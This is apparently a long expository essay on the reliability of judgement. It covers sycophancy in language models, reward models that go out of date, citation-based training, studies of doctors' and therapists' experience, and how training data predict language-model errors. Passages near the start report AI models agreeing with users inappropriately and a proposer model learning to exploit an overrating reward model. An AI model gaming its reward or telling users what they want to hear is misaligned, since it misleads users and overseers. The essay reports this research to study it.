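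Rater feedback may not be the main source of sycophancy. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three open models whose developers had published a copy from each stage of training. Before preference training, the developers had trained the models to imitate example answers. After that stage, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92 per cent of their scores after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. Rater feedback may still have contributed indirectly, because developers often use other language models to write the example answers, and those models may have had preference training.

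*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) helps reconcile such findings with the older explanation by separating two kinds of sycophancy. The researchers examined 13 versions of models from five families. Models that had only learned to predict text already shifted towards a wrong answer suggested in the question, and they shifted further when the suggestion came from a professor rather than an unreliable source. But these models mostly kept their answer if a user merely objected afterwards. Every version with later training gave up its answer more often than the original, even when the two had been equally sure of it. The later training included example answers as well as preferences, so raters may be responsible for only part of the change.

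A count of changed answers can mislead unless the models being compared were equally certain to begin with. A model may change its answer less often because it was surer, not because it gives the user's opinion less weight. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) adds that researchers usually score sycophancy with an automated grader that nobody has compared with people's perceptions.

A model's behaviour also depends on what it knows about the user. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a matching user profile directly before the question increased inappropriate agreement by about 7 points across 14 models. The models received no further training, so nobody could have told from even a complete training history how often a model would wrongly agree with a particular user.

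### Reward models that go out of date

A reward model can predict well at the start of training and badly later, because training changes the answers it scores. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, measured this decline. They trained one language model to propose changes to the design or training of other language models. Testing every proposal would have been too expensive, so a second model used the results of 100 real experiments to predict how much each proposal would help, and these predictions served as the rewards.

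Early in training, the second model correctly identified the better of two proposals 72 per cent of the time. After 128 training steps, given the same 100 results, its accuracy was only 37 per cent, which is worse than guessing. The proposer had learned to suggest whatever the second model overrated. In one case, the predictions favoured a change that made the trained model worse, and the share of relevant proposals that included it rose from 30 to 79 per cent.

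The researchers also ran a version in which they periodically tested some of the highest-rated proposals and gave the results to the second model. Its final accuracy was 61 per cent, and the share of proposals with the harmful change fell to 8 per cent. Testing randomly chosen proposals instead led to much smaller improvements, probably because it often missed the mistakes that training was about to reinforce.

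A restaurant owner who overrates a supplier discovers the mistake when the fish arrives, but training a proposer on fixed predictions provides no such correction. Lin and colleagues' reward model predicted the results of experiments, so models of raters' preferences may lose accuracy at a different rate. The same cause is still present, because training also pushes a language model towards answers that the raters never compared. A reward model's accuracy on the original comparisons is therefore weak evidence of its accuracy on the answers a language model gives after long training.

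### Learning from citations

Researchers are also training language models to judge scientific ideas, whose value may not be clear for years. Several groups use citation counts as the feedback. Tong and colleagues collected 720,341 pairs of papers, each pair from the same field and period but with a clear difference in citations. They trained a model to pick the more cited paper from the titles and abstracts. It was right 82.7 per cent of the time, up from 69.7 per cent before training, and did equally well on papers published after those it had learned from. GPT-5.4, without this training, scored 81.6 per cent.

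This result is impressive as a prediction of which paper other researchers will cite more, because citations are then the outcome itself. But if the question is which paper is right or important, citations are ratings from a very large group of researchers, who cite papers they build on, papers they criticise and papers that everyone in the field mentions. The model saw only titles and abstracts, so it could not have checked whether the papers' results were correct.

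Kale, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Learning to Ideate for Scientific Impact*, call citations a noisy proxy for how much other scholars take up an idea. They warn that training on pairs of abstracts makes a judge sensitive to fashionable topics and to how the abstract phrases its results. To reduce this, they trained a model to predict citations from a paper's goal and main idea, without its results. It put 48.0 per cent of papers in the correct citation class out of five, compared with 27.7 per cent for GPT-5. They then used its predictions to train another model to propose ideas. In their evaluation, these ideas had a higher estimated impact, but nobody carried out the research to see whether they worked.

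The choice of feedback can determine which judge looks best. *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026) compares five ways of having language models review papers. Measuring them against human reviewers' scores, later citations and a conference's acceptance decisions produced three different rankings. On 126 papers, the human reviewers' scores correlated at 0.57 with citations, so approval by a few expert readers is related to use by a whole field, but far from the same. The best automated method's scores correlated at 0.38 with citations.

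*ReviewGuard* (2026) gives an automated reviewer more reward the closer its rating of a paper is to a fifth of that paper's later citations, capped at ten. A paper needs about 50 citations for the top rating. A correct and useful paper in a field with only 20 active researchers might never get that many, and the reviewer would learn to rate such papers low.

### When raters can check the answer

Rater feedback can be sound when checking an answer is easier than producing one. Finding the factors of a large number is hard, but anyone can check them by multiplying. A customer who can't build a wardrobe can still see whether its doors close. In such cases, the rater's approval carries nearly the same information as the outcome.

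However, the raters must be able to make the check, and the judge must not learn to get wrong answers past it. Suppose a model gives 20 right answers and 80 wrong ones, and raters approve all the right answers and 5 per cent of the wrong ones. They approve 24 answers, of which 83 per cent are right. If the model learns to make its wrong answers so plausible that raters approve half of them, the raters approve 60 answers, of which only a third are right. Wen and colleagues' raters had become easier to fool in this way.

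Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, tested how much it matters whether users can see the outcome. Small language models worked on tasks for simulated users by day, and each night trained on the attempts that seemed to have succeeded. In an online shop, the users knew whether they had received what they asked for. When the models learned from the true outcome, their average score rose from about 13 to 63 out of 100 in two weeks. When they learned only from users' clear approval, three of five models reached between 54 and 61, and the other two hardly improved. Clear approval was rare, so each model had at most seven attempts to learn from, but all of those attempts had in fact succeeded.

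Kongsilp next used more realistic users, who sometimes thanked the model for trying and left without buying anything. A program that interpreted their reactions mistook some of these thanks for approval, and as a result three of five models almost stopped completing purchases. A stricter program, which first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict, kept four of five models close to the best score for two weeks. Their scores then fell for reasons Kongsilp could not establish, although few of the attempts they learned from were failures.

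In a customer-service test, the users could not see the database that showed whether the model had done what they asked. The program usually understood their thanks correctly, but 80 per cent of the attempts it accepted had failed. One customer, for example, thanked the model for cancelling flights although it had not completed the task. After a month of learning from customers' reactions, the larger of the two models tested fell from completing 23 per cent of its test tasks to 4 per cent. Training on true outcomes also lowered its overall score, to 13 per cent, so misleading approval cannot explain the whole decline. The difference was clearer on airline tasks, which the models had practised. The average score on these was 35 per cent after learning from outcomes and 2 per cent after learning from customers' reactions.

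## How much experience people have had, and of which cases

Even accurate feedback teaches a person little if it covers only a few cases. Patients and clients rarely know how many cases a professional has learned from, so they often go by years in the job. Studies of doctors and psychotherapists have found this to be a poor guide to performance.

### Doctors' years in practice

*The Relationship between Clinical Experience and Quality of Health Care* (Choudhry, Fletcher and Soumerai, 2005) reviewed 59 articles that related doctors' performance to their age or years in practice. *Physicians' clinical experience and its association with healthcare quality* (2021) reviewed research published between June 2004 and November 2020, and its results look very different from those of the 2005 review.

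| Performance with more experience | 2005 review, 62 evaluations | 2021 review, 63 evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| Better on some or all measures | 2 (3%) | 27 (43%) |
| No association | 13 (21%) | 22 (35%) |
| Worse on some or all measures | 45 (73%) | 14 (22%) |
| Better at first, then worse | 2 (3%) | Not listed |

The most consistent results in the 2005 review were about knowledge. Older or longer-serving doctors knew less in all 12 evaluations. In one, researchers asked 1,211 doctors about treatments for heart attacks. Doctors under 40 were more likely to believe in treatments that trials had shown to save lives, and less likely to believe in routine lidocaine, which trials had discredited.

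Many of the other evaluations measured whether doctors followed current guidelines. A doctor can fall behind on guidelines and still be good at recognising a sick patient, so these results are better evidence of outdated knowledge than of poor intuition. A study of 278 psychiatrists comes closer to measuring judgement. For each additional ten years of age or practice, their odds of correctly diagnosing depression were 41 per cent lower. However, the researchers counted an answer as correct if it matched what four national experts had agreed on, so some of the older psychiatrists' errors may have been disagreements with those experts.

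Few of the studies looked at what happened to patients. The strongest of those few covered 39,007 heart attack patients and found that mortality rose by 0.5 per cent for each year since the doctor had graduated. That estimate was only about twice its standard error, so the true increase could be close to zero.

Both reviews counted results instead of averaging them. A small study therefore counts as much as a large one, and "no association" may only mean that a study had too few doctors to detect one. The reviews also covered different periods and measures, which could explain much of their disagreement. The 2021 review found that experience was associated with safer care, particularly in surgery.

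In *Physician Age and Patient Outcomes*, Heybati, Jacox and colleagues (2026) likewise found that older surgeons' patients were generally less likely to die, while the limited evidence on non-surgical care favoured younger doctors. Surgeons may learn more from experience than other doctors because they often find out within days that an operation went wrong. But weak surgeons may also stop operating, which would leave better surgeons in the older group. All 17 studies in the review were observational, and the reviewers rated seven at severe or critical risk of bias.

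### Psychologists and psychotherapists

*The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (Spengler, White and colleagues, 2009) examined whether experience makes mental health clinicians more accurate in judgements such as diagnosis and prognosis. It combined research from 1970 to 1996 on 4,607 clinicians and found an effect of d = 0.12, where d is the difference in average accuracy between more and less experienced clinicians, divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary. An update with research from 1997 to 2010 found d = 0.16, with a confidence interval from 0.05 to 0.26.

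These effects are real but very small. If accuracy follows a bell curve, the more experienced of two clinicians would be more accurate about 53 to 55 per cent of the time.

Most of the studies compared people who all had some clinical training, so they could have missed a large improvement at the beginning of training. One study compared complete novices with experienced clinicians and found d = 1.71, which means the clinician would be more accurate in about 89 per cent of clinician-novice pairs. This suggests that the first few years may matter much more than the next twenty, though a single study can't establish the shape of the learning curve.

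Comparing different people at one point in time has another problem. The Society of Clinical Psychology's *Do psychotherapists improve with time and experience?* points out that therapists with long and short careers may differ in many ways besides experience. For example, they may have had different training, or the less successful ones may have left the profession.

Goldberg, Rousmaniere and colleagues (2016), in *Do psychotherapists improve with time and experience?*, avoided this problem by following the same therapists over time. They had data on 170 therapists and 6,591 patients, covering 4.73 years per therapist on average and almost 18 at most. On average, patients improved very slightly less as their therapists gained experience, whether measured in time or in cases. Some therapists did improve, and on average fewer patients dropped out early as their therapists gained experience.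 Germer, Weyrich and colleagues (2022), in *Does practice really make perfect?*, repeated the study and largely found no association between experience and results.

A patient's recovery depends on many things besides the therapist's judgement, so these studies don't measure accuracy directly. They also covered only a few years of most careers. Still, they are strong evidence against assuming that a therapist with 15 years' experience will get better results than one with 10.

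Therapists often get little information about whether their decisions were right, which may be why they don't improve. In another 2016 study, Goldberg, Babins-Wagner and colleagues followed therapists who worked with a clearer feedback system and found that their results did improve with experience. Those therapists may have differed from the others in more than their feedback, so the comparison only suggests that feedback made the difference.

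### Deliberate practice

The psychologist Anders Ericsson had a different explanation of why long experience often fails to produce skill. He argued that people stop improving once their work no longer challenges them. Someone who plays tennis only against beginners, for example, will level off however many hours she plays. To keep improving, Ericsson argued, people need deliberate practice, which Larrick and Feiler describe as conscious work on a specific task that differs from what the person already does easily but is relevant to future challenges. A doctor might study the symptoms of a disease she has never treated.

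Ericsson's research is also the source of the popular claim that expertise takes about 10,000 hours. Researchers arrived at this figure by finding experts and adding up their hours. People without early promise tend to give up, so Larrick and Feiler suggest reading the figure as the time a gifted person needs, not the time that would make an average person an expert. The time needed also varies a great deal, and some chess players have reached a very high level in about 3,000 hours.

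In 2014, Brooke Macnamara, David Hambrick and Frederick Oswald combined 88 studies to find out how much of the variation in people's performance could be explained by deliberate practice.

| Field | Share of variation explained |
|---|---|
| Games | 26% |
| Music | 21% |
| Sports | 18% |
| Education | 4% |
| Professions | Less than 1% |

In games, practice explained 26 per cent of the variance in performance, which means that the person who has practised more would be the better player in about 67 per cent of pairs. In the professions, it explained less than 1 per cent, so the figure is at most 53 per cent. Practice also explained more in predictable activities, such as running, than in unpredictable ones, such as handling an emergency in an aircraft. This fits Kahneman and Klein's condition that there must be regularities to learn.

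Ericsson replied that many of the studies had not measured deliberate practice as he defined it, with a teacher who sets individual goals and gives immediate feedback. In a 2019 reanalysis, he and Kyle Harwell kept only the studies they thought came close enough to this definition. In those studies, practice explained 29 per cent of the variation, or 61 per cent after they corrected for measurement error.

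His objection is particularly strong for the professions, where few people have a coach who sets them exercises and corrects them. A weak link between hours and performance in these jobs may show only that the hours included little deliberate practice. But this also makes his theory less useful for judging professionals, since we can't use the amount of deliberate practice to assess someone who has never had any. All these figures are also correlations, and talented people may practise more because they enjoy succeeding. If so, even the lower estimates exaggerate the effect of practice.

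### Counting cases instead of years

Years in a job bring changes that affect performance in opposite directions. *Cognitive perspectives on maintaining physicians' medical expertise* lists five for doctors. Memory may decline with age, knowledge from medical school may fade, and standards may change after training ends. Doctors also see more patients as the years pass, but may specialise and lose broader skills. A study could therefore find no effect of years because ageing cancels out a large benefit from seeing patients.

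Years of experience are also a poor guide to how many relevant cases someone has seen. Suppose a family doctor sees 250 feverish children a year, and one in 500 has a serious infection. She sees one such infection every two years, or ten in a 20-year career. A hospital paediatrician who sees 50 such infections a year passes that total in less than three months. The paediatrician's first year is better training in recognising serious infections than the family doctor's whole career, at least if both learn how each child's illness turned out.

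The best evidence that the number of cases matters comes from *Physician age and outcomes in elderly patients in hospital in the US* (Tsugawa, Newhouse and colleagues, 2017), which covers 736,537 admissions under 18,854 hospitalists, doctors who treat only hospital patients. Hospitalists work in shifts, so which one a patient gets depends largely on when the patient arrives. Older doctors are therefore unlikely to have had sicker patients, and the patients' recorded characteristics were similar across doctors' ages.

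Within the same hospital, 10.8 per cent of patients died within 30 days if their doctor was under 40, compared with 12.1 per cent if the doctor was 60 or older. That is about one extra death for every 77 patients. But the difference depended heavily on how many patients a doctor treated each year.

| Doctor's admissions per year | Change in the odds of death for each 10 years of the doctor's age |
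|---|---|
| Under about 90 | +19% |
| About 90 to 200 | +6% |
| Over about 200 | +1%, not distinguishable from zero |

The doctors who treated the most patients also had the lowest patient mortality overall. Regular practice may keep a doctor's skills and knowledge current, which would make the number of recent cases more informative than age. However, the study did not assign workloads. Some older doctors may treat few patients because their health is failing, and those who still manage over 200 admissions a year may be unusually able. Mortality also depends on the quality of care as a whole, not only on the doctor's judgement.

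Radiologists who read mammograms provide a more direct test, because later events can confirm their judgements. In 2011, Diana Buist and colleagues published a study of 120 American radiologists who had read about 784,000 screening mammograms. Those who read more each year raised fewer false alarms and found a similar proportion of the cancers. As with the hospitalists, the difference may partly reflect who chooses to read many mammograms.

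The number of cases doesn't always predict results. *Clinician Volume and Outcomes Among Patients Admitted to Nursing Homes* found no meaningful difference in outcomes between the patients of clinicians who saw many nursing home residents and those of clinicians who saw few. More than half of the clinicians saw fewer than ten residents a year. Most evidence for a benefit comes from surgery. Becker's Hospital Review's *Surgeons get better with experience, study shows* describes a review that found surgeons improved with both years of experience and number of operations, but separately for each procedure. Having done 500 hernia repairs is therefore weak evidence that a surgeon is good at removing gall bladders. In some studies, surgeons eventually stopped improving, and in three their performance later declined.

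People learn little from even a large number of the right cases if they never find out the outcomes. Davis and Solomon (1989), in *Experience, Expertise and Expert-Performance Research in Public Accounting*, explain this using auditors, who check companies' accounts. An auditor who estimates how many hours a job will take can compare her estimate with the actual hours. But when she judges how large an error would have to be to matter, no correct figure exists to compare her judgement with. Her colleagues can only ask whether she could justify her decision, so she learns to make decisions she can justify. Davis and Solomon think this is why studies that measured auditors' expertise by years of experience produced inconsistent findings.

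A useful history would therefore count cases like the present one whose outcomes the person learned, and record how recent and varied they were. Recent cases matter because treatments, accounting rules and patients change. Variety matters because people learn when a method applies by using it in different circumstances. Skills can carry over between similar tasks. In one experiment that Davis and Solomon describe, practice with one word processor reduced the work of learning another by 60 to 90 per cent. The studies of hospitalists and radiologists counted all cases, whether or not the doctors learned what happened to the patients. It is reasonable to infer from how people learn that the number of cases with known outcomes would predict accuracy better, but these studies did not test this.

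### Where a person's skill ends

Skill can be narrow. Chess masters remember a briefly seen position from a real game much better than novices do, but they lose this advantage when the pieces are in random positions. Larrick and Feiler also describe an experiment on diagnosing skin diseases in which trainee doctors did better when they read a list of the visible signs before looking at a photograph. Dermatologists and family doctors did worse with the list, although everything on it was correct, because their skill depended on examining the skin in their usual way. A dermatologist's record with patients in her clinic may therefore overstate her accuracy when a colleague describes a rash over the phone.

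Kahneman and Klein use the term "fractionated expertise" for professionals having real skill in some of their tasks and none in others. They took the idea from the three professions that appeared on both of Shanteau's lists, and they think it is typical of professionals. The fund managers who bought well but sold badly are a clear example.

Experts' weaknesses at particular tasks seem to have different causes. Financial analysts who can't tell which shares are underpriced probably lack valid cues. Auditors' weakness at detecting fraud may instead come from poor feedback, because they soon learn whether customers have paid their invoices, but a successful fraud may never come to light. Weather forecasters predict rain and temperature better than hail. Hail is much rarer than rain, so forecasters have fewer chances to learn its signs, though it may also be inherently harder to predict.

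These causes need different remedies. More cases with known outcomes might make an auditor better at spotting fraud, and forecasters could study records of past hailstorms. Practice would not help the analyst if prices already reflect everything she could know.

Expertise can make someone worse at a closely related task. Organisers often choose accomplished performers to judge competitions because they expect them to be the most accurate. Larson and Billeter (2017), in *Adaptation and fallibility in experts' judgments of novice performers*, found that expertise made judges more accurate in high-level competitions but less accurate in low-level ones. Experts also gave harsher ratings than novices or people with intermediate skill.

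Their explanation is that people distinguish best between things close to what they are used to. An expert is used to nearly ideal performances, so she notices small differences between excellent singers, but two beginners may both just sound bad to her. The error comes from giving nearly the same score to beginners who differ in quality. Harshness alone would not cause it, because if she took two points off every beginner's score, the best beginner would still win.

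Here, more experience predicts better judgement of some performers and worse judgement of others, which is a problem for anyone who judges reliability by the amount of experience. Whoever appoints a judge for a children's singing contest should ask whether she has recently taught or judged children, and give less weight to her own success on stage. It is unclear how far the result extends beyond competitions. An experienced doctor who mostly treats very sick patients might also find it hard to rank mild illnesses, but that would need to be tested separately.

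### Do experts notice unfamiliar cases?

Narrow skill would be less dangerous if experts knew its limits. Klein and Kahneman have different expectations about whether experts do, because they have different professionals in mind.

Klein has in mind people who perform the same task throughout their careers but sometimes meet a strange case. He regards noticing that a case is strange as part of real expertise. Good doctors, for example, realise when a patient's symptoms fit no familiar illness and start a deliberate search for the cause. The fire officer who ordered his men out of the house before the floor collapsed also noticed a mismatch that he could not explain. Klein adds that engineers, weather forecasters and logistics specialists typically refuse to give opinions outside their field, and know who is better qualified to answer.

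Kahneman is more concerned with people who use their knowledge for a new purpose. An intelligence analyst may know a conflict very well and have received plenty of feedback on her short-term predictions. When someone asks her how the conflict will look in ten years, she has the same knowledge and feels similarly confident. Feedback on long-term predictions is late, sparse and ambiguous, so she may never discover that her skill doesn't extend that far.

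Both descriptions could be right, because the warning signs differ. An expert who knows the normal patterns can see that a patient's strange combination of symptoms breaks them. Nothing looks unusual to the analyst, because the country, the leaders and the reports are all familiar and only the question has changed. Kahneman and Klein distinguish noticing a broken pattern in the world, which experts do well, from recognising where one's own judgement came from, which people generally do badly.

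Klein's view is also hard to use as a practical rule. If "true experts" are by definition people who notice when a case is unfamiliar, an outsider can't identify one without already knowing whether she notices such cases. Unfamiliar cases can also look ordinary. Kahneman and Klein mention firefighters in a skyscraper whose structural supports had unexpectedly lost their heat shielding. The firefighters had no opportunity to learn how such a building would behave, and they may not have been able to see the damage.

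*A Meta-Analysis of Confidence and Judgment Accuracy in Clinical Decision Making* gives Kahneman's view some indirect support. It combined 36 studies of 1,485 clinicians and found only a small relationship between their confidence and their accuracy. But that result covers mental health judgements in general and mostly concerns a profession with poor feedback. Kahneman and Klein suggest that people know their limits better in professions with standard methods, clear feedback and direct consequences for mistakes.

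A hospital could test each of its radiologists on 100 scans of conditions she sees every week and 100 of conditions she has hardly ever seen, all with confirmed diagnoses and shown in random order. For each scan, she would give a diagnosis and say how confident she was and whether she would consult a colleague.

Suppose she gets 90 of the familiar scans right and 50 of the unfamiliar ones. If Klein is right about her profession, her average confidence should fall from about 90 per cent to about 50 on the unfamiliar scans, and she should ask for help much more often. If Kahneman's worry applies, her confidence will stay near 90 per cent. The hospital would have to use its records to decide which conditions were unfamiliar, because asking her would leave out the cases she wrongly took to be familiar.

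A second test would use familiar scans but ask a different question, such as which patients will still be alive in five years. If she passed the first test and failed the second, colleagues could rely on her to flag a strange scan, but they should not treat her confidence in a prognosis as evidence that she is good at prognosis.

### Talent

People with the same training and feedback can still differ greatly in skill, partly because some learn much faster than others. Every normal child learns to tell cats from dogs, but many dedicated chess players never become grandmasters.

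Macnamara and colleagues estimate that practice accounts for 26 per cent of the variation in performance among players of a game. If so, the spread among players who have practised equally is still 86 per cent as wide as the spread among all players. With Ericsson and Harwell's highest estimate of 61 per cent, it is 62 per cent as wide. Talent need not account for all of this remaining variation, because some players had better teachers or started younger, and people remember their hours of practice imperfectly.

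A professional's good history of training and feedback supports an estimate of how well people with that history usually perform, but with a wide margin of error for the individual. The margin is narrower if the profession tests its members and removes those who fail to learn, because those who remain are more alike. A licence that requires only a set number of years narrows it much less.

Another difficulty is that exceptionally talented people may see things that colleagues with the same training do not. Kahneman and Klein say that Bobby Fischer and Garry Kasparov recognised patterns that other grandmasters could not find by themselves, though those grandmasters could tell that the idea was right once someone led them through it. Similarly, few people quickly find the word that goes with "dive", "light" and "rocket", but almost everyone accepts "sky" on hearing it. When others can check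 an answer like this, they don't need to know how the person who found it acquired the ability.

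## What a learned system's objective and training data predict about its errors

Developers choose a learned system's training examples and its objective, the quantity that training increases or reduces. The examples can therefore be listed, at least in principle, whereas an outsider can rarely list the cases a human expert learned from. Someone who knows the examples and the objective may be able to predict where the system will go wrong before anyone tests it. Researchers have made such predictions about language models and weather models, with good but uneven results. The errors of Go-playing programs are much harder to predict, because almost nothing in their training looked wrong.

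### Errors that come from predicting text

*Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) argues that one should predict a language model's strengths and weaknesses from the problem it had to solve in training. For most of its training, that problem is predicting the next word of internet text, which specialists call autoregression. The approach comes from the study of animals. For example, Clark's nutcrackers, which store thousands of seeds a year and have to find them months later, do better on tests of spatial memory than scrub jays, related birds that depend much less on stored seeds.

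"Embers of Autoregression" predicted that models would do worse on rare tasks than on common ones of equal difficulty, and worse when the correct answer is an improbable piece of text, even if the task has only one correct answer. The second prediction is more surprising, because decoding a secret message by a fixed rule should give the same result whether or not the message is a likely thing to write.

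The argument uses Bayes' rule. Given some input, a system that predicts text should favour the output with the highest value of

P(input | output) × P(output)

The first factor measures how well the output fits the input, and the second measures how common the output is as text. If only one output fits, the second factor makes no difference. But a model estimates the fit imperfectly, so several outputs will seem possible and the more common ones have an advantage.

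Suppose a model is decoding a word whose correct solution is "sloth", and its working is imperfect, so the coded letters fit "sloth" only nine times as well as "cloth". If the two words were equally likely in that sentence, "sloth" would get a probability of 90 per cent. If "cloth" were 100 times likelier, "sloth" would get only 8 per cent. If the model's working then improved so much that the letters fit "sloth" 999 times as well, "sloth" would get 91 per cent, even with "cloth" still 100 times likelier in the sentence. McCoy and colleagues claim only that models' behaviour should resemble the results of this calculation, not that models carry it out.

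The main experiment used shift ciphers, which replace each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. The researchers took 100 sentences from a news service and made improbable versions of them by replacing some words with unlikely ones of the same length, then shuffling most of the words. "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" became "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" With a shift of 13 places, GPT-4 decoded the original sentences with 51 per cent accuracy and the improbable ones with 13 per cent.

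The prediction about rare tasks also held. A shift of 13, which people on internet forums use to hide spoilers, is about 60 times as common in internet text as a shift of two. GPT-4 did much better with 13, although the two ciphers are equally simple. It decoded one message with a shift of 12 as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet", which is fluent English but almost entirely wrong. The correct answer was "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning."

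McCoy and colleagues claimed only that some tasks would be harder than others. They chose tasks on which they expected errors and gave the models only simple instructions, so their results do not show how often GPT-4 was wrong in ordinary use, or whether it could have done these tasks with better instructions.

### What reasoning models changed

Since GPT-4, developers have trained models with rewards for reasoning correctly. McCoy, Yao and colleagues repeated some of the tests on o1-preview, an early OpenAI model of this kind (*When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, 2024). It did far better than GPT-4 on rare tasks. It formed acronyms from the first letters of a list of words with 100 per cent accuracy, and from the second letters, a much rarer task, with 99.9 per cent.

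o1-preview was still more accurate when the correct answer was a probable sentence. On shift ciphers, its accuracy ranged from 47 per cent for the least probable sentences to 92 per cent for the most probable. Some effects of task rarity also reappeared when the researchers made the tasks harder. For example, o1-preview sorted words that all began with "i" more accurately into alphabetical order than into reverse alphabetical order. It wrote much more hidden working for the second-letter acronyms than for the ordinary ones, though it got nearly all of both right.

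This is roughly what the "sloth" calculation predicts. Better working reduces the advantage of common answers but doesn't remove it while any uncertainty remains. McCoy and colleagues also point out that a prediction should account for every kind of training a model has had. An observer would have underestimated o1-preview by considering only next-word prediction, or missed its remaining weakness by considering only the rewards for reasoning.

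Later evidence is similar. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (Malek, Ge and colleagues, 2025) changed well-known puzzles so that the answers became trivial. Models that solved the originals tended to fail the easy versions, often in ways that suggested they had memorised the originals. Reasoning models still had trouble with unfamiliar problems. *Strategy-Induct* (2026) tested a method of writing better instructions for models, which helped more with uncommon cipher shifts than with common ones.

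Familiarity does not always predict accuracy, however. *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (2026) asked models about the effects of policies that researchers had already studied. Models were not detectably more accurate about studies with more citations, though the estimate may be too imprecise to rule out a benefit from familiarity. They were right only 39 per cent of the time about a famous study in which fining parents for collecting their children late from daycare made lateness more common. That result is counterintuitive, so a model may have seen the study many times and still favour the answer that sounds more natural.

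### Rare programming languages

Programming allows a cleaner comparison, because researchers can pose the same problem in a common language and a rare one. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) gave models 80 problems in Python and in five "esoteric" languages, invented mostly as jokes or puzzles. It used the number of public code repositories in each language to estimate how much of that language was in the models' training data.

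The first column of scores below gives the best result across five models and five prompting methods. The second comes from a later study, *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (Sharma, Thorat and Chopra, 2026), which let GPT-5.4 edit files, run its code without limit and submit each answer up to three times.

| Language | Public repositories | Best score, first study | GPT-5.4 with tools |
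|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 684,596 | 100% | Not tested |
| Brainfuck | 2,028 | 6.2% | 98.8% |
| Whitespace | 125 | 0% | 100% |
| Befunge-98 | 86 | 11.2% | 100% |
| Unlambda | 25 | 1.2% | Not tested |
| Shakespeare | 11 | 2.5% | 100% |

The first study fits the prediction that models fail on tasks where they have had little training. But the difficulty of the languages could also explain the failures, since their inventors deliberately made them awkward and most human programmers would struggle with them too. Among the five rare languages, the scores also don't follow the number of repositories. Befunge-98 had far fewer repositories than Brainfuck but a higher score.

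The second study shows how a correct prediction about a skill can lead to a wrong prediction about results. Instead of writing Brainfuck themselves, the strongest agents (models working with tools) often wrote Python programs that generated the Brainfuck code, then tested and corrected those programs. When the researchers forbade this, GPT-5.4 solved 29 of the 80 Brainfuck problems instead of 79, and Claude Opus 4.6 solved 27 instead of 64. Both models were weak at writing Brainfuck directly, but they could work around this by using Python, which they had been trained on extensively.

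An observer therefore has to consider what tools a system will have, and whether it can use them. Six agents scored within 7 percentage points of each other on a popular test of ordinary software repairs, but their scores on the rare languages ranged from 11.3 to 99.7 per cent. Describing the Python strategy to weaker agents hardly helped. When the researchers supplied working helper code, Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 64 Brainfuck problems, up from 12, but the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 solved only 7, up from 4.

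### Facts that appear only once

Some errors are easier to predict from the training data than from the objective. Language models rarely get Einstein's birthday wrong, because it appears in many texts. But in 2025 the model DeepSeek-V3 gave three different wrong dates when someone asked it three times for the computer scientist Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. Researchers call such plausible falsehoods hallucinations.

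*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) connects the rate of such errors to the share of facts that appear only once in the training data. The explanation uses Alan Turing's method for estimating how much a sample has missed. Turing estimated the chance that the next observation will be something new as the share of observations so far that are the only one of their kind. For example, a birdwatcher who has seen most of her species only once should expect to keep finding new ones, but if she has seen every species many times, she has probably seen nearly all there are.

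Suppose a model's training text contains 10,000 statements of people's birthdays, and 2,000 of them concern people whose birthday appears only once. By Turing's estimate, about 20 per cent of further statements from the same source would concern people whose birthdays the text doesn't give. The model has neither seen those birthdays nor learned a pattern that predicts them, so a date it gives will be right about once in 365 attempts. If it gives dates for such people as often as the source does, roughly 20 per cent of its statements about birthdays will be false. The birthdays that appear once are used to estimate how often unseen ones would come up, and the model may still get them right.

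The theorem is more cautious than this summary. With a probability of at least 99 per cent,

error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here s is the share of training examples whose question no other example answers, E is the smallest number of wrong answers available to any question (364 for birthdays), and N is the number of training examples. The last term, δ, measures one kind of miscalibration, the difference between the probability the model gives to a set of high-probability answers and how often those answers occur in the source of its training data.

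For a perfectly calibrated model with s at 20 per cent, the guaranteed minimum error rate is 18 per cent with 100 million examples and about 8 per cent with a million. With the 10,000 statements in the example, the third term alone is 0.90, so the theorem guarantees no minimum, though 20 per cent may still be a good estimate.

The theorem also assumes that the training data contain no errors, that there is only one way to state each fact and that people ask about things as often as the training data mention them. Kalai and colleagues expect more errors if any of these assumptions fails, which would make the theorem's minimum too low. The more important assumption is that the facts follow no pattern. A model that has never seen a particular sum may still get it right by using the rules of arithmetic, so the share of sums that appear once in the training data would be a poor guide to its errors.

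Calibration matters just as much. Training a model to predict text tends to make the calibration error δ small, because if the model's probabilities were systematically too high or too low, rescaling them would improve its predictions. A model that always answers "I don't know" makes no false statements, but it is badly calibrated as a predictor of text. Kalai and colleagues therefore regard hallucinations as inevitable only for base models, which have been trained only to predict text. Later training can teach a model to decline a question, so the minimum does not apply to the assistants people use.

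Some simple errors have causes other than missing facts. When asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3". A related model, R1, spelled out the word letter by letter and correctly answered one. The two models probably had similar training data, so Kalai and colleagues attribute the error mainly to V3 being poorly suited to the task. Someone who knew only the training data would have had no reason to expect the models to answer differently.

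### Tests and criticisms of the minimum

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the theory on simple models that learned lists of facts about films. They trained each model on 10,000 statements and varied how often the facts repeated. As the share of "monofacts" (facts that appear only once) rose from 0 to 100 per cent, the share of false statements rose from about 0 to about 50 per cent. The increase was smaller than one for one, but this does not contradict the theorem, because the models also became less well calibrated as monofacts became more common.

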